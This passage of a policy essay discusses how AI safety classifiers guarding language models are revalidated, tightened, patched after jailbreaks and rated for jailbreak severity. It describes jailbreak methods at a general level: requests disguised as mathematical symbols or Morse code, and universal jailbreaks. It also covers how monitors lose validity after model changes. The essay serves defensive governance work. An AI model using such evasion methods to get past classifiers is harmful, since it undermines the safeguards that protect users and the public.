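That is a heavy burden for an update that mostly let people discuss symptoms and lab results. To reduce it, outsiders could review a list of future exceptions in advance, such as questions about a user's own test results, with a limit on new misses for each. Later updates that only added exceptions from the list could then go out at Level 2. Exceptions for dual-use subjects such as virology would still need the full procedure.

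### A new model behind the same classifier

In the third case, the company replaces the guarded model with a more capable one and leaves the classifier untouched, but much of the evidence may have lapsed. The four verdicts from *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* help sort it:

| Evidence | Likely verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Miss rate of a classifier that reads only users' requests | Unchanged for the same requests | The text and weights are the same |
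| Miss rate of a classifier that reads the model's answers | Revalidation required | The new model writes differently |
| Scores from a classifier that reads internal activations | Stale | The activations have different patterns |
| Rate at which the model itself refuses | Stale | It belongs to the old model |
| Estimate of what an attacker gains from a miss | Stale | The new model can do more |
| Proof that all traffic passes through the classifier | Unknown | The new model may have new routes |

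The estimate of an attacker's gain is easy to forget. Srivastava splits the expected loss from a failure into three factors:

$$E[L] = P(F)\,P(H\mid F)\,E[S\mid H,F]$$

For a classifier, $F$ can stand for a harmful request that gets through, $H$ for harm that results from the answer, and $S$ for the severity of that harm. If the classifier is unchanged, $P(F)$ may stay the same while a better model raises both the chance that a miss leads to harm and the severity of that harm. If that chance triples, expected harm triples too, and the company would have to cut a 5% miss rate to about 1.7% to offset the increase. Nobody can measure these probabilities precisely for something as rare as a biological attack, so the formula is more useful for showing which evidence needs replacing than for calculating a risk.

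*Recursive Governance* (2026) addresses a similar problem with a monitor that compares an AI agent's reasoning with a baseline recorded under a particular language model. When the provider releases a new version of that model, the baseline becomes meaningless, and the monitor may raise false alarms or give a false sense of coverage. The paper proposes suspending the agent, discarding the baseline and reinstating the agent only after it passes validation again, with no waivers for the two highest risk tiers.

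A company that builds its own model can keep a new version from users until the tests are finished, but a company that uses a vendor's model may not be able to. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that a vendor can update a model outside the system owner's control, so the owner can't assume that the configuration it assessed will stay the same. The owner should ask the vendor for a fixed version, and stop relying on the old evidence if the vendor won't provide one.

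Not every small revision of the guarded model needs Level 4. Level 3 is enough if tests show no new dangerous abilities and the classifier doesn't read activations.

### Does tightening deserve lighter review than loosening?

There is a good argument for treating misses and false alarms differently. A miss could contribute to a catastrophe and may never be discovered, whereas a false alarm usually wastes some of a user's time, and users complain about it. The EU's rule for bank models is similarly stricter about changes that let a bank hold less capital.

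*Governed AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) applies the same idea to supervision of AI agents that write code in regulated industries. Moving a task to lighter oversight requires at least 20 clean deployments in a row, no anomalies, a rejection rate below 5% and approval from the compliance department. A task moves to stricter oversight immediately after an incident or anomaly. The 20-deployment requirement is less demanding than it looks, because a process that fails 14% of the time has about a 5% chance of producing 20 clean deployments in a row.

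But a team that tries to tighten a classifier may accidentally loosen part of it. When Sangfor retrained its guardrail to catch misinformation about territorial sovereignty, the F1 score on that threat rose from 24.62 to 98.98. In the same update, the score on a published attack that disguises requests as mathematical symbols fell from 78.20 to 70.80, Ming and colleagues report. Sangfor's deployment rule didn't cover this attack because the guardrail had not yet been trained to detect it. F1 reflects both missed threats and false alarms, so some of the drop may have come from extra false alarms. Even so, a reviewer who approved the update because it was meant to tighten the guardrail would have had no reason to check for the drop.

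False alarms can also do harm. The factory vehicle that brakes for nothing is safe only if whatever is behind it can stop, and blocking a request is likewise harmless only in some circumstances. It can do harm when a hospital's security team can't get help with an attack in progress, or when a doctor gets a worse answer from a weaker model. Legitimate research can also look dangerous. Anthropic's example is the blood-pressure drug captopril, which scientists developed by isolating toxic components of snake venom. A classifier that blocked such work for a year could do more harm than the misses it prevented, although nobody could count the treatments that were never developed.

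Too many false alarms may also weaken protection. Users who tire of them can switch to a product with weaker safeguards, and managers come under pressure to loosen the classifier in a hurry. Anthropic loosened its cyber safeguards only two months after tightening them in July 2026.

Lighter review is therefore justified for changes that by design can't increase misses, such as a lower threshold or an extra classifier that can only add blocks. Intending to reduce misses doesn't guarantee that they will fall, so a retrained classifier should go through the same paired test whether its developers wanted fewer misses or fewer false alarms.

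### How quickly can a classifier learn a new attack?

Leaving a classifier unchanged also has risks. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) describes a jailbreak detector trained on one month of labelled data and tested on the following nine months. It became steadily less accurate as attackers changed their methods. Individual attacks can appear much faster. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, notes that the UK's AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in six hours of testing.

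Classifiers can also adapt quickly. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) put a small classifier, Llama Guard 2, in front of three language models and simulated six kinds of jailbreak. They gave the defence one successful example of each kind, had another model write about 1,000 imitations of each, and retrained the classifier on the imitations together with harmless requests. The attacks' success rate fell by 99.6%.

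The attack success rate fell by 93.6% on altered versions of the same attacks, such as a harmful request in Morse code instead of a simple letter-shifting cipher. For every 1,000 attacks of each kind that would have worked before, about 4 familiar ones and 64 altered ones would still succeed. The researchers chose the alterations themselves, so an attacker who could probe the patched classifier might do better.

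Peng and colleagues also reset the threshold after retraining so that the classifier would refuse about as many harmless requests as before. As a result, the patched classifier could miss older attacks that its predecessor caught.

Most of the time needed for an update usually goes on work other than training. *AdaptiveGuard* reached its best defence against new kinds of attack after a median of two update steps, although the slowest took 38. At Sangfor, a typical 16-hour update includes about five hours to generate training examples, three to check them, six to train the model and two for people to confirm that the threat is real and prepare examples of it. Ming and colleagues deliberately kept this human step because an attacker could otherwise mistrain the system by feeding it false examples.

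### Which jailbreaks count as emergencies?

A shortened procedure needs a clear entry condition, or staff will use it for every update that is running late. Anthropic's draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, published in July 2026, could provide one. It has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Anthropic adds up scores on four questions:

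- How far does the jailbreak take attackers beyond the tools they already have?
- How many different targets or tasks does it work on?
- How little effort and skill does it take to turn the jailbreak into a working attack?
- How easily can an attacker find or obtain it?

If the first score is zero, the jailbreak is CJS-0 regardless of the other scores. Otherwise, the total sets a minimum level, which assessors may raise but not lower. They might raise it if the jailbreak exposes a serious unknown flaw in widely used software, if no quick fix exists, or if attackers could combine it with another open weakness. The minimum makes it harder for a company to justify a lower rating, although the company can still score the four questions leniently.

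The announcement that introduced the idea gives a response time for only the most severe class, such as a jailbreak that attackers are using to devastate power grids or banks. Anthropic promises to begin deploying preliminary mitigations "immediately" once it has confirmed the severity. The promise sets no time limit for confirmation, so a company could spend a week on the assessment and still meet it. Anthropic is also setting up a team to watch the main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock.

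The dispute over Fable 5 in June 2026 shows that a jailbreak's severity rating can depend on who assesses it. Anthropic found that weaker models could produce the same results as the jailbreak Amazon reported, so its scale would presumably have given the jailbreak zero for capability gain and classed it as merely informational. The government, however, considered it serious enough to impose export controls. CNAS recommends that two government bodies, CAISI and the National Security Agency, run a permanent process to reproduce each reported jailbreak, test it on other companies' models and rate its severity. Its proposed ratings overlap with Anthropic's but add "depth", meaning whether the jailbreak works for a single question, a long conversation or an extended task by an AI agent. Responses would range from patching the jailbreak to restricting access to verified users or withdrawing the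 model.

### An emergency procedure for classifiers

The safest quick fix is to add protection without removing any. Staff can train a new classifier on the reported attack, run it alongside the old one, and block whatever either flags. This can't increase misses, so it fits Level 2 even when the harm is severe. If training would take too long, staff can immediately lower the threshold or temporarily send all requests on the subject to a weaker model.

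A workable sequence, again an inference rather than an established practice, would be:

1. An on-call reviewer confirms that the attack is real and rates its severity.
2. Staff add the extra block and check that the reported attack now fails, that known harmful requests still fail, and that false alarms on a sample of recent traffic stay below an emergency limit.
3. They record the change, name the person responsible for it and set a review date, perhaps a week away.
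4. Before that date, red-teamers try variations on the attack, and staff measure the false alarms on live traffic.
5. An independent reviewer decides whether to keep the extra classifier, remove it or fold it into a retrained version, which then goes through Level 3.

If staff miss the review date, the block should stay in place, because lifting it automatically would expose users to the same problem again. The case should then go to a senior manager, to keep pressure on staff to finish the review.

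Sometimes an additive fix isn't possible because running two classifiers would be too slow, or because the new one would block so much ordinary work that the product becomes unusable. If staff have to replace the old classifier before full testing, the on-call reviewer should approve the replacement, and the company should keep the old version running in shadow to find any request that only it would have caught.

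### Does approval slow the defence too much?

Critics of prior approval can argue that it leaves gaps open longer. If Sangfor can close a gap in 16 hours and approval takes three days, attackers have 88 hours to exploit it instead of 16. Ming and colleagues report that the pace of updates now depends on how quickly threats appear and updates pass release review, rather than on engineering effort. Bloomfield and colleagues advise weighing the risk of an update against the risk of not updating, which may be greater when someone has found a critical flaw.

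Approving the plan in advance removes most of this delay, because the reviewer's work is finished before the attack arrives. *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface* (2026) argues for this approach in software that helps decide who gets credit. If developers fix the list of permitted edits and the rule for accepting them, they can describe, before the system goes into use, every version it could reach. A range of thresholds can be approved this way, since a reviewer can examine every value between 0.50 and 0.60. Nobody can list the weights that retraining might produce, so a retraining plan has to set a maximum rise in misses for each type of harm instead, measured against a fixed reference version.

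Sangfor's deployment rule is already a simple plan of this kind, and the company's record suggests how much such a plan could cover. Between April and June 2026, 15 new threats needed an update, and the automated process resolved 14 of them. The other was an attack in a language with little training data. The process failed on it twice and then passed it to human experts. A good plan should require this handoff when an update can't pass its tests.

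The plan's weakness is that the people who write it also choose its tests. Sangfor's plan would have allowed the drop in performance on the mathematical attack. For severe harms, the reviewer should require tests for attacks that the classifier has not yet learned to catch, and should revise the plan whenever red-teamers find a drop in performance that the plan allowed.
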